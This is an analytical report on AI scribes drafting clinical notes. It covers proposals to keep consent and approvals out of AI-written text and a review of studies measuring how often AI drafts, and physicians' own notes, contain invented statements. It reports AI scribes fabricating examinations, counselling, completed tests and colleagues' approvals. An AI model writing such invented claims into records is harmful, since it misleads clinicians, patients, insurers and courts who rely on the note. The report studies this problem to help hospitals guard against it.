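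Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises ONC's reasons for the removal: clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and other federal rules already deal with the safety of algorithms. A large majority of public commenters opposed the removal. Some argued, as the article does, that the cards were really for the hospital staff who choose and monitor software. This answers ONC's first reason well, because a hospital committee can use a model card before buying a tool even if no doctor ever opens it. But ONC's experience should also caution supporters of labels on notes, because clinicians rarely looked at the information even when it was available.

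The new rule may help labelling indirectly. In the final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), ONC says it wants to build future certification requirements around FHIR, the format that can carry AIAST, but it has not committed to requiring the label. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to ask for them again with every model update. A hospital that wants to know who or what wrote each part of its notes could use the same contracts to require AIAST labels, Provenance records and a direct connection between the scribe and the EHR.

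## The case for barring AI from writing consent and approvals

An AIAST label marks "Cardiology was consulted and agreed" as drafted by software, but the sentence stays in the note even if it is false. On a stricter view, software should never write that a patient consented or a colleague approved. The note would say so only if someone had recorded that act separately. Otherwise the field would read "not documented".

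Most of a note summarises what people said, and a slightly loose summary can still be useful. But other people treat a statement of consent or approval as evidence that someone gave permission, and a plausible guess can't provide that evidence. If a model added "patient consented" to every note and was right 98% of the time, a reader still couldn't tell which 2% were wrong.

### Who holds the view

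Nobody appears to have made the full case for barring AI from writing consent and approvals. The psychiatrists Roth and Ayers come closest in *AI scribe functions in psychiatric practice* (2026). They discuss the mental status examination, the part of a psychiatric note that describes how a patient looks, behaves, speaks and thinks. Audio cannot capture eye contact or the smell of alcohol, so they want developers to leave such fields empty or flag them for the clinician to fill in. They would also let clinics reserve whole sections, particularly the assessment, for the clinician to write. Roth and Ayers don't discuss approvals, but their reasoning about audio would also cover a call to a cardiologist that the microphone didn't pick up. They present their suggestions as their own clinical reasoning, not as validated guidelines.

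Others share parts of this view about patients' consent. *Legal Permission Is Not the Same as Patient Trust* (2026), from the British vendor iatroX, tells clinics that a template must not record consent to treatment merely because the patient accepted the scribe. In *The General Consent Trap*, the newsletter writer samashoo wants consent to recording to be documented by a checkbox at check-in or a timestamped entry in the chart. Sisson quotes Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center in Washington, who wants clinics to ask for this consent separately and more than once, and to let patients withdraw it.

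Some clinicians already apply a partial bar. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, they often use the AI scribe only for sections they consider reliable.

Official guidance mostly relies on review rather than a ban. Atiku (2026), in *Regulating the drafting fiction*, analysed 74 official documents, 13 of them directly about AI scribes. Those 13 treat the clinician's verification as the central safeguard. Atiku recommends clearer standards for verification and protected time to do it, which falls well short of banning particular sentences. Some vendors are moving in the opposite direction. Aduvera's *Photography Disclaimer Template for Clinical Documentation* advertises automatically drafted notes with "designated sections for patient consent", though with links to the transcript.

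### How the design would work

The EHR would keep consents, approvals and orders in fields separate from the note's text. Each entry would record who agreed, to what, when and how (by signature, in person or by telephone), and who made the entry.

The drafting model could read the consent and approval fields but not write to them. Ordinary access controls can enforce this, just as they stop a receptionist from signing a prescription. The rule then doesn't depend on the model following instructions, which matters because models do not reliably leave gaps empty. Roth and Ayers describe an experiment in which researchers gave a leading medical language model a cancer case without enough information to determine the stage. Under direct prompting, the model gave a definite stage every time, although another model flagged the uncertainty.

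Simple code, with no language model, would then turn each entry into a sentence, such as "Dr Lee (cardiology) approved apixaban by telephone at 10:15 am on 13 November; entered by Dr Shah." Without an entry, the note would say "Cardiology approval: not documented" rather than "not obtained", which would be a new false statement if the clinician had made the call but forgotten to record it.

The model could still put an invented approval in the free text of the note, so the software would also have to scan the draft and remove any claim of consent or approval that has no matching entry. "Will discuss with cardiology" could stay because it is only a plan. This scan is the weakest part of the design because access controls can protect the fields completely, but a scanner can miss claims in the free text. It would easily find "patient consented" but could miss "patient keen to start today", which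 implies agreement without stating it.

The rule also has to cover template text, because a ban that applied only to language models could leave in place recording-consent lines like those in the blood-thinner draft and Saucedo's chart.

Clinicians could still type their own account. If a doctor typed "cardiology agreed", the software could offer to create an entry. It should not refuse the sentence, because in an emergency a doctor may need to write down a colleague's advice at once.

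### Consent as structured data

FHIR already has a resource for storing consent. According to HL7's *Resource Consent*, the current draft of the specification, it can record consent to share data, undergo treatment or take part in research. Suppose the clinician rang the patient back, explained the risk of bleeding and got a clear yes. In the published version of the standard, R5, the entry might look like this, with invented details:

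```json
{
  "resourceType": "Consent",
  "status": "active",
  "category": [{ "text": "Treatment: start apixaban" }],
  "subject": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
  "date": "2026-11-12",
  "grantor": [{ "reference": "Patient/example" }],
  "decision": "permit",
  "verification": [{
    "verified": true,
    "verifiedBy": { "reference": "Practitioner/example" },
    "verifiedWith": { "reference": "Patient/example" },
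    "verificationDate": ["2026-11-12T16:20:00-08:00"]
  }]
}
```

The "grantor" is the person who gave permission, and "verification" records who confirmed it with them. The main date field can't hold a time, so the time appears under verification. An electronic consent form could create this entry, with the form attached, when the patient signs on a tablet. The clinician would create it for spoken consent. But HL7 lists no field for how the patient agreed, so a system would have to add one to display "by telephone".

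Treatment consent is also less developed than privacy consent, the only use that HL7 has fully modelled. *FAST Consent*, HL7's guide to managing consents, covers only privacy. Two hospitals could therefore store the same agreement to surgery in different ways. The resource records the choices of patients or people acting for them, so a cardiologist's approval would need a different resource.

The status codes include "entered-in-error", which lets staff mark a mistaken consent as invalid, and "not-done". Software shouldn't use "not-done" to fill a gap, because a missing entry doesn't establish that the conversation didn't happen.

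### A precedent in controlled-substance prescribing

American prescribing rules already separate drafting from authorising. Under the federal rules for drugs such as opioids in eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions*, first published in 2010, an assistant may enter the details of a prescription, but only the prescriber may sign it.

Before signing, the prescriber sees the patient's name, the drug, the dose, the quantity and the directions, and marks the prescription as ready. While those details are still on the screen, the software displays a statement that the next step is a legal signature. The prescriber must then provide two of the following: a password or similar secret, a biometric such as a fingerprint, and a separate physical device. If anyone changes the key details of the prescription after it is marked ready, the prescriber must review it again. The software must not send an unsigned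 prescription to the pharmacy, and it must log who did what and when.

The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) oversees electronic prescribing of controlled substances. Its *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances (EPCS) Q&A* (2023) explains that only people whose identity has been confirmed may receive signing credentials. A drafting model could fill in the prescription form, as an assistant does now, but could not sign it.

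The same arrangement would work for colleagues' approvals, since a cardiologist in the same health system already has a login. It would work less well for patients, because they don't carry signing devices and in most clinics a member of staff would enter their spoken consent. Two-factor signing would also be excessive for a joint injection.

The rules' monthly log is also worth copying. Within seven days of the end of each month, the software must give prescribers a log of the controlled-substance prescriptions issued in their name. Prescribers who discover one they did not sign must report it within one business day. Unlike the clinician's signature, a transcript check or a label, a similar list of approvals would alert the cardiologist to an approval recorded in their name.

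### Current practice on consent to recording

The case for a separate entry is strongest for consent to recording, because staff should ask before the microphone is on. Samashoo gives the order as "Talk → Consent → Click" and warns that, in states where everyone must agree to a recording, a clinician who asks after pressing record is recording evidence of their own violation.

California is one of those states. The California Telehealth Resource Center's *Ambient Listening (AI Scribe) Consent Guide* (2026) tells clinicians to get explicit permission from everyone in the room before recording, at every visit. Permission can be spoken, but a sign on the wall is not enough. UC San Diego Health told Sisson that it combines "an annual written consent" with spoken consent from the patient and everyone else in the room at each visit. A system with separate fields would record these as two entries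 with different dates, so the annual form could not produce a line saying the patient consented today.

Other places ask for less or word the question differently. UTHealth Houston's *Introducing*, a page for its clinicians on AI scribes, accepts either spoken consent at each visit or blanket consent with a right to opt out. In New South Wales, the Health Professional Councils Authority's *Why AI scribes still need human oversight* requires informed consent and suggests getting it before the consultation, since the discussion can take time. NHS England relies on implied consent, so the field in an English note should say "informed, no objection" rather than "consented", which would imply that the patient had been asked a question that clinicians there don't have to ask.

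Much of this advice ends with ready-made wording for the note. The California guide suggests "AI scribe explained; patient verbally consented/declined". The *Suggested Patient Consent Script and Documentation Statement* from the University of Calgary's Cumming School of Medicine offers a paragraph that makes at least six claims. It states that someone discussed the scribe's purpose, the clinician's review, the privacy and accuracy risks and the right to decline, that the patient agreed, and that the clinician reviewed and edited the note. If a clinician pastes it in before reading the draft, the last claim is false when entered. The school also supplies wording for patients who refuse or change their minds, and a consent field needs those options too.

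Even when a patient does consent, the explanation they were given may have been bad. Baum (2026), in *Patient perspective on AI scribes*, gives doctors a script for telling patients that the AI "only records medical details we discuss", but UTHealth Houston explains that the software picks up the entire conversation, including small talk. Vendors also supply consent forms. Insight Health's *Patient consent for ambient listening technology* asks patients to acknowledge, among other things, that they understand how their information will be handled and stored. The stored entry should therefore identify the script or form the patient was given.

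The version of the consent form could matter in court. *Children's hospital sued for allegedly sharing patient conversations to train AI model* (Van Alstin, 2026) reports a lawsuit against Dayton Children's Hospital in Ohio. A parent says nobody told them the scribe was on, and the complaint alleges that the vendor used recordings to improve its products without proper consent. The hospital strongly disputes the allegations. A dated entry linked to the exact form would help either side show what a family had agreed to.

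Patients are also more comfortable with some uses of AI than others, and a single "AI consent" box would hide those differences. Roth and Ayers cite a survey of 103 patients at one site, in which 63% were comfortable with AI for routine notes, 43% for help with treatment planning and 30% for help with diagnosis.

### Orders, referrals and insurance requests

AI tools also draft referral letters and requests for insurers' approval. NHS England's list of scribe functions includes filling in parts of the health record and suggesting tasks such as referrals.

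An invented approval can do more damage here because someone may act on it before anyone rereads the note. If the AI that drafted the blood-thinner note also wrote an order with the comment "cardiology agrees", a pharmacist might set aside a reasonable doubt about the dose. In an insurance request, the same comment could help persuade a reviewer to pay. Apixaban isn't a controlled substance, so the two-factor rules would not stop the order or the request.

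Under the stricter design, the model could draft orders, referrals and requests, but a named person would have to release each one. Any statement that a colleague had approved would come from the approval field. If that field was empty, the document would show that no approval was recorded, and the software could hold back any order that the hospital requires a second opinion for. As with controlled substances, changing the drug or dose after sign-off would cancel the release.

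Sisson describes a California insurance law, in force since 2025, under which only a licensed physician or other qualified professional may decide whether care is medically necessary. The law doesn't stop software from drafting the clinic's request, so a reviewer who follows it could still rely on an approval that a model invented.

### Clicks, conversations and false entries

The design limits the extra work for clinicians, which is the obvious objection to it. They don't need to click anything when nothing happened, because "not documented" is the default. The prescribing rules allow one two-factor sign-off to cover several prescriptions for the same patient, provided the prescriber has marked each one as ready. A clinician could likewise confirm the recording, the drug and the cardiologist's approval together at the end of a visit.

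But if the default is "not documented", a clinician who explains a drug carefully and forgets the field might end up with a note that looks worse than one that doesn't mention the discussion at all. Insurers and courts may read that entry as proof that the discussion never took place. Managers would then press staff to fill in the fields, and the easiest way to do that is to tick the box for every patient.

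That would bring back the template problem in a more convincing form, because a false entry with a name and a time looks more reliable than a stock phrase and travels to other systems as data. Hospitals would have to forbid preset ticks and look for suspicious patterns, such as forty consents entered in one minute or a consent timed before the patient arrived. These checks would catch careless entries more often than deliberately false ones.

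Consent given in conversation is harder to handle. Patients usually agree to a new tablet by talking, and a yes/no field cannot capture an answer like "I suppose so". Clinicians might also put less effort into the explanation if they came to regard the entry as the consent itself. One remedy is to let the software show the relevant passage of the transcript beside the empty field. The clinician would read the patient's words, decide whether they amounted to agreement and save them with the entry. This is slightly less strict, since software chooses the passage, but the clinician still has to state that the patient consented.

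The design protects much less against invented quotations and reasoning. A quotation can appear in any section, and no separate act creates one. The scan would remove the false quotation about bleeding risk only because it asserts consent, so an invented quotation about chest pain would pass. In a psychiatric example from Roth and Ayers, "Patient denies suicidal ideation" implies that the clinician asked directly and the patient said no, whereas "does not endorse" leaves open whether anyone asked. The first phrase can imply a conversation that never happened without mentioning consent or approval.

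The closest equivalent to a bar for reasoning is to require clinicians to write the assessment themselves. Roth and Ayers think that doctors work out what they believe partly by writing, and that reviewing a finished draft may not involve the same thinking. They acknowledge that nobody has tested this for AI-drafted psychiatric notes. Clinicians may lose less time than expected, because they already edit the assessment and plan more heavily than any other section. A clinic that wants to keep AI drafts of this section can ask clinicians to explain their reasoning aloud to the patient so that the model can transcribe it.

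### How the four views treat the blood-thinner draft

| View | "Consented to recording" | "Cardiology … agreed" | Quotation about bleeding | "Because of fall risk" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rely on the signature | Stays unless the clinician deletes it | Stays unless the clinician changes it to a plan | Stays unless the clinician remembers the patient's hesitation | Stays unless the clinician notices the reason isn't theirs |
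| Check against the recording | Flagged, but so is a true statement if staff asked before recording | Flagged, because the call contains only a plan | Fails the exact-word search | Flagged by a strict checker, perhaps not by a lenient one |
| Label machine-written text | Origin clear only if the system also marks templates | Stays, marked as AI-drafted | Stays, marked as AI-drafted | Stays, marked as AI-drafted |
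| Bar AI from writing it | Replaced by "not documented" | Replaced by "not documented"; the plan can stay | Removed if the scan recognises it as a claim of consent | Stays, unless clinicians must write the assessment |

A hospital can combine these approaches, but each takes time or money, so the choice depends partly on how often drafts contain invented statements. If false approvals are extremely rare, a hospital would find it hard to justify separate fields for every new tablet, but might still want them before surgery.

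Signatures, transcript checks and labels all need an attentive reader to notice invented content. A bar would rely less on alertness to prevent invented consent and approvals, but just as much to prevent invented reasoning.

The views also differ on legal responsibility. If the law punishes only people who knew a statement was false, the penalties behind the signature rule are a weaker threat, because a clinician who signed without reading could truthfully deny knowing. With separate fields, a person would normally have to enter a false consent under their own login, which would make it harder to blame the software.

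## How often AI drafts contain invented statements, and how notes written by people compare

There seems to be no published figure for how often AI drafts invent a consent or an approval. Researchers have counted invented or seriously wrong content of all kinds in drafts that no clinician had yet corrected. Their results range from 1.47% of sentences to about a third of notes. One team found errors in 28% or 97% of notes, depending on what it told the reviewer to count. Notes written by people also describe many things that never happened, which makes it harder to tell whether AI scribes have made records worse.

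### A census of three commercial scribes

Fox and colleagues made the most detailed count in August 2026. They work at Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and none of the products they tested was their own. Of their 142 consultations, 57 were recordings of British doctors with actors as patients, 45 were simulated American outpatient visits, and 40 were written by the researchers. Two of the three AI scribes listened to audio. The third received a transcript and wrote two notes from it in different formats, so there were 565 notes in all.

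In the first stage of the search, which was deliberately broad, the AI model Claude Opus 5 went through every note twelve times. Eleven passes each looked for one type of error, such as a wrong dose or a statement attributed to the wrong person, and the twelfth looked for anything else. The model found 13,678 suspected errors and rated 5,898 of them important enough to go to the next stage.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.5, a model from another company, then tried to refute each suspected error, and a third model decided when they disagreed. About one in ten suspected errors remained, 618 in all. They came from 177 notes, or 31.3% of the total (95% confidence interval 27.0% to 35.6%).

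The 31.3% covers more than invented statements. Of the 618 findings, 143 were omissions, 181 were additions, 207 were things the note got wrong, and the rest were misplaced or hard to classify.

The rate also depends on which consultations the researchers chose. It was 43.4% for notes from the British recordings, 28.3% for notes from the American visits and lower still for notes from scenarios the team had written. The three products had rates of 21.3%, 40.4% and 42.3%. The scribe with the lowest rate worked from transcripts, so it could not make transcription errors of its own, and Fox and colleagues decline to rank the three.

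Excluding invented names, sexes and calendar dates, which a patient record might have prevented, lowers the share of notes with an error to 24.8%. This is only a rough guide to the error rate of a scribe connected to the EHR, because a record might also prevent other errors or introduce new ones.

### The findings closest to invented consent and approvals

The largest group, with 111 findings, concerns allergies and medicines. Four smaller groups are more relevant here because they involve notes that record someone as having done something they had not done.

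| What the note claimed | Findings | Consultations affected | Scribes affected | Findings graded critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A physical examination, when the patient had only described symptoms remotely | 42 | 10 | 2 | 42 |
| A completed test, when the clinician had only planned it | 32 | 11 | 3 | 30 |
| Counselling that did not occur, or a patient's "no" to a question nobody asked | 20 | 8 | 2 | 15 |
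| An issued prescription or order, when it was only one of the options | 14 | 4 | 2 | 14 |

"Critical" means the error could plausibly affect a patient's care or safety. An AI model assigned the grades on a three-step scale. Two clinicians regraded 32 findings from across the census, agreed with the model on 25 and differed from it by one step on the other seven.

The table counts findings, and one error can produce more than one finding. For example, a false rash counts twice if the pass for invented content and the pass for invented examinations both pick it up. Fox and colleagues had a model group findings that one correction would fix, which reduced the 618 findings to about 265 distinct errors and the 42 examination findings to about 13. A cruder method, which compared the wording of the findings, gave between 352 and 529 distinct errors overall, so the 265 is an estimate. Double counting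 does not affect the 31.3%, because a note counts once however many findings it has.

The third row, with 8 of 142 consultations (5.6%), is the closest figure to a rate for invented sentences like "risks discussed". The true rate for invented counselling could be lower, because the row also includes invented denials of symptoms, or higher, because the reviewers rejected nine in ten suspected errors. A similar percentage can't be calculated for invented examinations because the researchers had no reliable count of remote consultations.

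### How the reviewer's instructions change the rate

Fox and colleagues then measured how much their strictness had affected the result. They had Claude Opus 5 judge 1,295 suspected errors from a sample of 115 notes again, using the same notes and transcripts and changing only the instruction. Under the strict instruction, the model had to reject an error "if at all defensible". Under the broad one, it had to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, however minor or arguable.

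| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| GPT-5.5, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models with a tiebreak, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, broad | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Switching from the strict instruction to the broad one multiplied the number of upheld errors by 8.5. Changing the model had a smaller effect, though it still doubled the share of notes with an error. Every error that the two-model panel upheld under the strict instruction also stood under the broad one, so the two standards differ in how much they count as an error but do not conflict over particular errors.

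Some of the additional errors are minor problems with how the note is organized. The panel upheld 4.3% of complaints about text under the wrong heading when given the strict instruction, and 88.5% when given the broad one. But the change also affects plans recorded as completed acts, one of the most likely ways for an invented approval to enter a note. Under the strict instruction, the panel upheld 25 of the 552 suspected cases of this kind in the full census. Under the broad instruction, it upheld at least 63% of suspected cases for every error type with a reasonable number of cases in the sample. If 63% held across the census, the panel would uphold about 350 of the 552.

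The two clinicians who checked the results leaned towards the broad standard. They reviewed 33 upheld findings and 13 suspected errors that the panel had rated important but rejected, without being told which were which. They accepted 32 of the 33 and all 13 of the rejected ones, which suggests that 31.3% is too low for what a practising clinician would call an error. However, since they accepted 45 of the 46 items, they may just have tended to agree with whatever the software showed them.

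Vendors' research also shows that measured error rates depend on what counts as an error and how the notes are reviewed. In one study that Fox and colleagues cite, the share of notes with a hallucination fell from 35.2% to 9.1% when clinically reasonable inferences were not counted as hallucinations. In another, an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of a set of AI notes, while unaided clinicians found them in 6.2% of the same notes.

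A hospital can't compare one vendor's 5% error rate with another's 20% unless the same reviewer judged both vendors' notes by the same instructions. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England requires organisations to obtain the supplier's error rate before adopting a scribe, but there is no official standard for calculating it. Fox's team has published its prompts so that buyers can run the same test, and estimates that the AI review costs about $530 for 565 notes.

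Even the broad count can miss errors. The first stage dropped 7,780 suspected errors as unimportant without anyone checking them, and errors that no pass noticed could not be counted. The consultations were in English and came from general practice and outpatient care, so the census gives no rate for hospital wards or operating theatres, where written consent and specialists' approvals matter most.

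### Counting by sentence, by memory and against a physician's note

*A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues, 2025) reports the lowest published hallucination rate. All seven authors are affiliated with Tortus AI, a London company in the market for AI-drafted clinical notes. According to a summary by Fox and colleagues, 50 doctors reviewed 12,999 sentences from notes written by language models and found hallucinations in 1.47% of them. The doctors also found that the notes had left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts.

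A hallucination rate of 1.47% of sentences may not be far from a rate of one note in three, because each note contains many sentences. If each sentence independently has a 1.47% chance of being hallucinated, the chance that a note of *n* sentences contains at least one hallucination is 1 − (1 − 0.0147)ⁿ, which is 26% for 20 sentences and 59% for 60. Errors probably cluster in bad notes, which would lower both percentages. Even so, a vendor can truthfully advertise that more than 98% of its sentences are free of hallucinations while a large minority of its notes contain one.

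The best figures from real visits come from the University of California, Davis. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-month pilot there in summer 2024, in which 31 doctors used an AI scribe to draft 7,545 notes. The doctors assessed 356 drafts from their own visits, usually on the same day. They reported omissions in 18% of the drafts and hallucinations, defined as made-up information that nobody had discussed, in 11.5%. In another 9.3%, the scribe had wrongly included or misattributed something people really said. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that the doctor thought could cause serious harm if left uncorrected.

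These doctors knew what had happened in the room, including anything the microphone missed, which no outside reviewer could know. But they had volunteered to try the scribe, and the method relied on their judgement of their own visits. The vendor study's gap between 24.4% and 6.2% suggests that unaided clinicians miss a lot, so 11.5% may be an underestimate.

The doctors rated each error from 0, for negligible risk, to 5, for serious and imminent risk. One example that Taylor and colleagues give of a zero is a draft that "inserted advice on substance abuse that the clinician did not discuss". This invented advice seems to be missing from the 11.5% rate, because all 41 hallucinations behind that figure scored 1 or more and the results table combines a score of zero with "no concerns". A court or an insurer may take such a sentence more seriously than a doctor thinking about physical harm would.

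*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) directly compares AI-drafted notes with notes by physicians. Several of its authors work for Suki, which makes the AI scribe they tested, and Fox and colleagues report that all the paper's authors disclose a relationship with the company. For each of 97 recorded outpatient visits in five specialties, the scribe and a specialist each wrote a note from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers then scored both notes without knowing which was which.

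The reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the physicians' notes, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.01). They rated the AI notes slightly less accurate, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.13, but more thorough. Overall, they preferred the AI note 47% of the time and the physician's note 39% of the time, seemingly because the AI notes were more thorough.

This 31% is close to the census's 31.3% only by coincidence. Palm and colleagues asked only whether any inaccuracy was due to hallucination, not how many hallucinations there were or what they concerned. They had also selected recordings with no identifying information, so the reviewers had less chance to find an invented name. The recordings date from October 2024, and a year later the team called the results somewhat outdated.

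Earlier figures deserve even less weight. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) – Powered Documentation Systems in Healthcare*, a systematic review, includes one test in which 4 of 11 notes contained fictitious elements and another that found an average of 23.6 errors per case. Both tests used ChatGPT to write the notes, not a commercial scribe.

### Ontario's tests of the scribes it approved

Governments have rarely tested the scribes that public bodies buy, and Ontario is the clearest exception. When the province's procurement agency, Supply Ontario, selected approved scribes for doctors and other health professionals, it gave every bidder the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals assessed the resulting notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) later examined the assessors' comments on the 20 approved products.

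Nine of the 20 products produced notes containing fabricated information. Some added steps to the treatment plan, such as blood tests or a referral for therapy, that nobody on the recording had mentioned. Evaluators also found the statement "no masses found", which would come from an examination or scan, although the recordings contained nothing about masses. Twelve products recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, and 17 missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

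The products won approval anyway because accuracy counted for only 20 of the 530 points available and there was no minimum score, so a bidder could have scored zero for accuracy and still made the list. A business presence in Ontario was worth up to 159 points.

Will Falk, a Toronto consultant, told Canadian Healthcare Technology (2026) that it was "not news" that scribes from 2024 hallucinated, and that every serious deployment assumes a clinician will review the notes. He is right that the tests are old and that the audit concerns how the province bought the products, not how they perform in clinics today. Two recordings per product are also far too few to estimate an error rate. But the notes contained inventions even though the vendors knew this was a test and produced the notes offline, where only a signed declaration prevented them from running a recording several times and sending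 the best result. Falk added that scribes "probably still do" hallucinate, and the census from August 2026 supports this.

An earlier evaluation in the province was more favourable. *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* (Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues, 2025), funded by Ontario's health ministry, tested six products on four simulated visits. The team rated the notes from all six good to excellent, though no product's notes were consistently free of errors. The two results are compatible because the team averaged scores for seven qualities, including organisation and conciseness, on a three-point scale, and a well-organised note can keep a high average despite one invented sentence.

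Fox and colleagues report that an evaluation of four AI scribes at Oxford University Hospitals in England found that accuracy varied more with the type of clinical work than with the product. They also cite a July 2026 report by the US Government Accountability Office, which found few independent studies of how accurate these tools are.

### The missing figure for consent and approvals

Like the census, the other evaluations report no separate figure for invented consent, approvals or quotations. Taylor and colleagues sorted errors into four broad kinds, the Ontario evaluators' comments fell under three themes, and Palm and colleagues asked one question about hallucination.

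This is not evidence that such inventions are rare. The census would have counted a false approval as an addition or a wrong statement, and some of the 55 findings that fit none of its 17 groups might be inventions of this kind. The test material also offered few occasions for them, because simulated GP consultations seldom involve consent to an operation or a call to a specialist. And when researchers play a recording to a scribe in an office, the test would miss any consent line that a health system adds through its own template, like the one Jose Saucedo's lawyer alleges.

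A hospital could measure its own rate of invented consents and approvals without much difficulty. Instead of sampling whole notes, it would collect the sentences in its drafts that state a consent or an approval and check each one against the recording, the chart and the people involved before deleting the audio. If it checked 300 such sentences and found no inventions, it could be about 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%. If only one note in fifty mentions a colleague's approval and a tenth of those approvals are invented, a study of whole notes would find invented approvals in 0.2% of them, but a reader who came across an approval would still have a one in ten chance of being misled.

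### What observers found when they checked doctors' own notes

Doctors' notes contained false entries long before AI scribes, and the best evidence comes from researchers who watched doctors work. For *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians’ Observed Behavior* (2019), Berdahl, Moran and colleagues followed trainee emergency doctors at two American teaching hospitals between 2016 and 2018. The researchers told the doctors that the study was about how they used their time, so that they wouldn't change their habits. Three of the 12 doctors withdrew after learning the study's real purpose, which left nine doctors and 180 patient visits.

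Observers recorded the conversations and noted each step of the physical examination as they saw it. The team then compared these records with the note's physical examination section and its review of systems, a list of symptoms the doctor has asked about, grouped by body system (heart, lungs, skin and so on). The typical note listed 14 systems, while the typical recording contained questions about five. Overall, the recordings confirmed 38.5% of the entries in the review of systems. Observers confirmed 53.2% of the 1,429 physical examination entries that someone in the room could have verified.

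Much of the gap in the review of systems came from one stock sentence. In 97 of 177 records, the doctor wrote some version of "all other systems negative", which the researchers counted as a claim to have covered all 14 systems. With that sentence excluded, the recordings confirmed 54.2% of the remaining entries. Berdahl and colleagues suspected that text the record system filled in automatically was a major cause, but they did not trace individual entries to a template. Doctors also had a financial motive, because Medicare had tied fees to the contents of the note since 1995.

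The unsupported entries were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the visit. For patients with an abdominal or urinary complaint, observers failed to confirm only 3 of 55 documented examinations of that area, but 27 of 33 documented examinations of the ears, nose and throat. The doctors apparently examined the relevant areas and filled in the rest with routine wording.

An entry the observers didn't confirm may still be true. UCLA Health's *Half of content in physicians' notes may be inaccurate, study finds* states that the observers, most of whom were undergraduates, may have missed details or been absent for some contact with the patient. A supervising doctor also signed each note and may have examined the patient separately. The study covered only nine trainees from one programme, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere. But the gap between 14 systems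 and five is too wide to be explained by inattentive observers.

Human scribes wrote notes for about half the visits. The recordings confirmed 36.7% of the review of systems when a scribe helped, close to the 40.1% confirmed when the doctor worked alone. The study was too small to detect a modest effect, but it provides no evidence that human scribes had solved this problem before AI drafts came into use.

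In a 2020 study, Weiner and colleagues sent actors with hidden recorders to 36 doctors. The actors posed as ordinary patients, and each played one of four set cases. Across 105 visits, the doctors' notes contained 181 false findings, or nearly two per visit, and 455 findings were missing or incomplete. The doctors did not know which patients were actors, so these notes are probably close to their everyday work.

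*Accuracy, thoroughness, and quality of outpatient primary care documentation* compared recordings of 49 visits with real patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs with the notes that 11 clinicians wrote. Thirty-one notes accurately reflected the conversation about issues the patient had raised, but only 21 did so for issues the clinician had raised. This may be because a clinician who means to cover something can easily write it up as if they had covered it fully.

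### Copied text

Copying from earlier notes is the other source of false statements that predates AI. Fox and colleagues cite research from 2010 in which 54% to 78% of the text in successive hospital notes duplicated earlier notes. These percentages don't measure errors, and most of the copied text may well have been accurate, since facts such as a patient's past operations don't change from one day to the next.

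Copying an attributed statement, though, can make it false. "Discussed with cardiology, who agree" is accurate on Monday if the call took place that day. By Friday, after four days of copying, the record appears to show five discussions. A copied "patient wishes to proceed" can also remain in the notes after the patient has changed their mind. Unlike statements a scribe invents, these sentences originally described a real event, and a reader can look back through the notes to find the date the wording first appeared.

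### Comparing the two

The 53.2% of examination entries that were confirmed can't be compared directly with the 31.3% of AI notes that had an error, because the first figure counts entries and the second counts notes. A rough comparison by note is possible. Three quarters of the emergency notes listed at least seven body systems as examined, while observers saw six or fewer examined in three quarters of the visits, so at least half the notes must have listed more than observers saw. On that measure, the trainee doctors look worse than the AI scribes. However, the strict panel in the census would probably have dismissed a false entry for an unnecessary ear examination as immaterial, and an AI draft might also have done badly if judged by the emergency researchers' checklist.

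The comparison by Palm and colleagues avoids this problem because the same reviewers judged both notes for each visit. Invented statements appeared in 20% of the physicians' notes and 31% of the AI drafts. The physicians worked from a recording, had never met the patient and presumably had no half-filled template, so the 20% is a poor estimate for a doctor typing from memory at the end of a shift. Each specialty also had only one physician author, so a single careless or careful writer could have shifted the result.

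Other comparisons use broad quality scores, and they disagree. In *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, assessors scored 18 pairs of notes. The AI notes scored higher overall (37.06 against 34.6 out of 40) but slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Fox and colleagues describe a larger American test in which eleven AI scribes and 18 human note-takers wrote notes on five standard cases. Thirty raters, who did not know the source of each note, scored the AI notes lower on every quality. Scores like these are a weak guide to invented statements. When two people used the original version of the scale to rate 220 emergency notes, their ratings hardly correlated.

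The evidence is good enough to conclude, contrary to common assumptions, that clinicians' own notes were not a faithful record even without AI, and that AI scribes invent statements often enough to plan for. Several independent teams found the problems in clinicians' notes by watching or recording visits. For AI drafts, doctors judging their own visits found inventions in 11.5%, and reviewers with the recordings found them in 31%. Daniel Yang of Kaiser Permanente called hallucinations "quite rare", which is defensible per sentence, or if he meant only the dangerous ones, but fits poorly with these rates for whole drafts.

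The errors also seem to differ in kind, though no study has tested this directly. The emergency doctors' unsupported entries were mostly standard, normal findings about parts of the body that nobody was worried about, so an experienced reader may discount an entry like "all other systems negative". The AI scribes' inventions are often specific and relevant to the complaint, such as the rash that the patient described over the telephone. If this difference is real, an AI scribe could produce fewer false statements than a doctor using a template and still mislead more readers.

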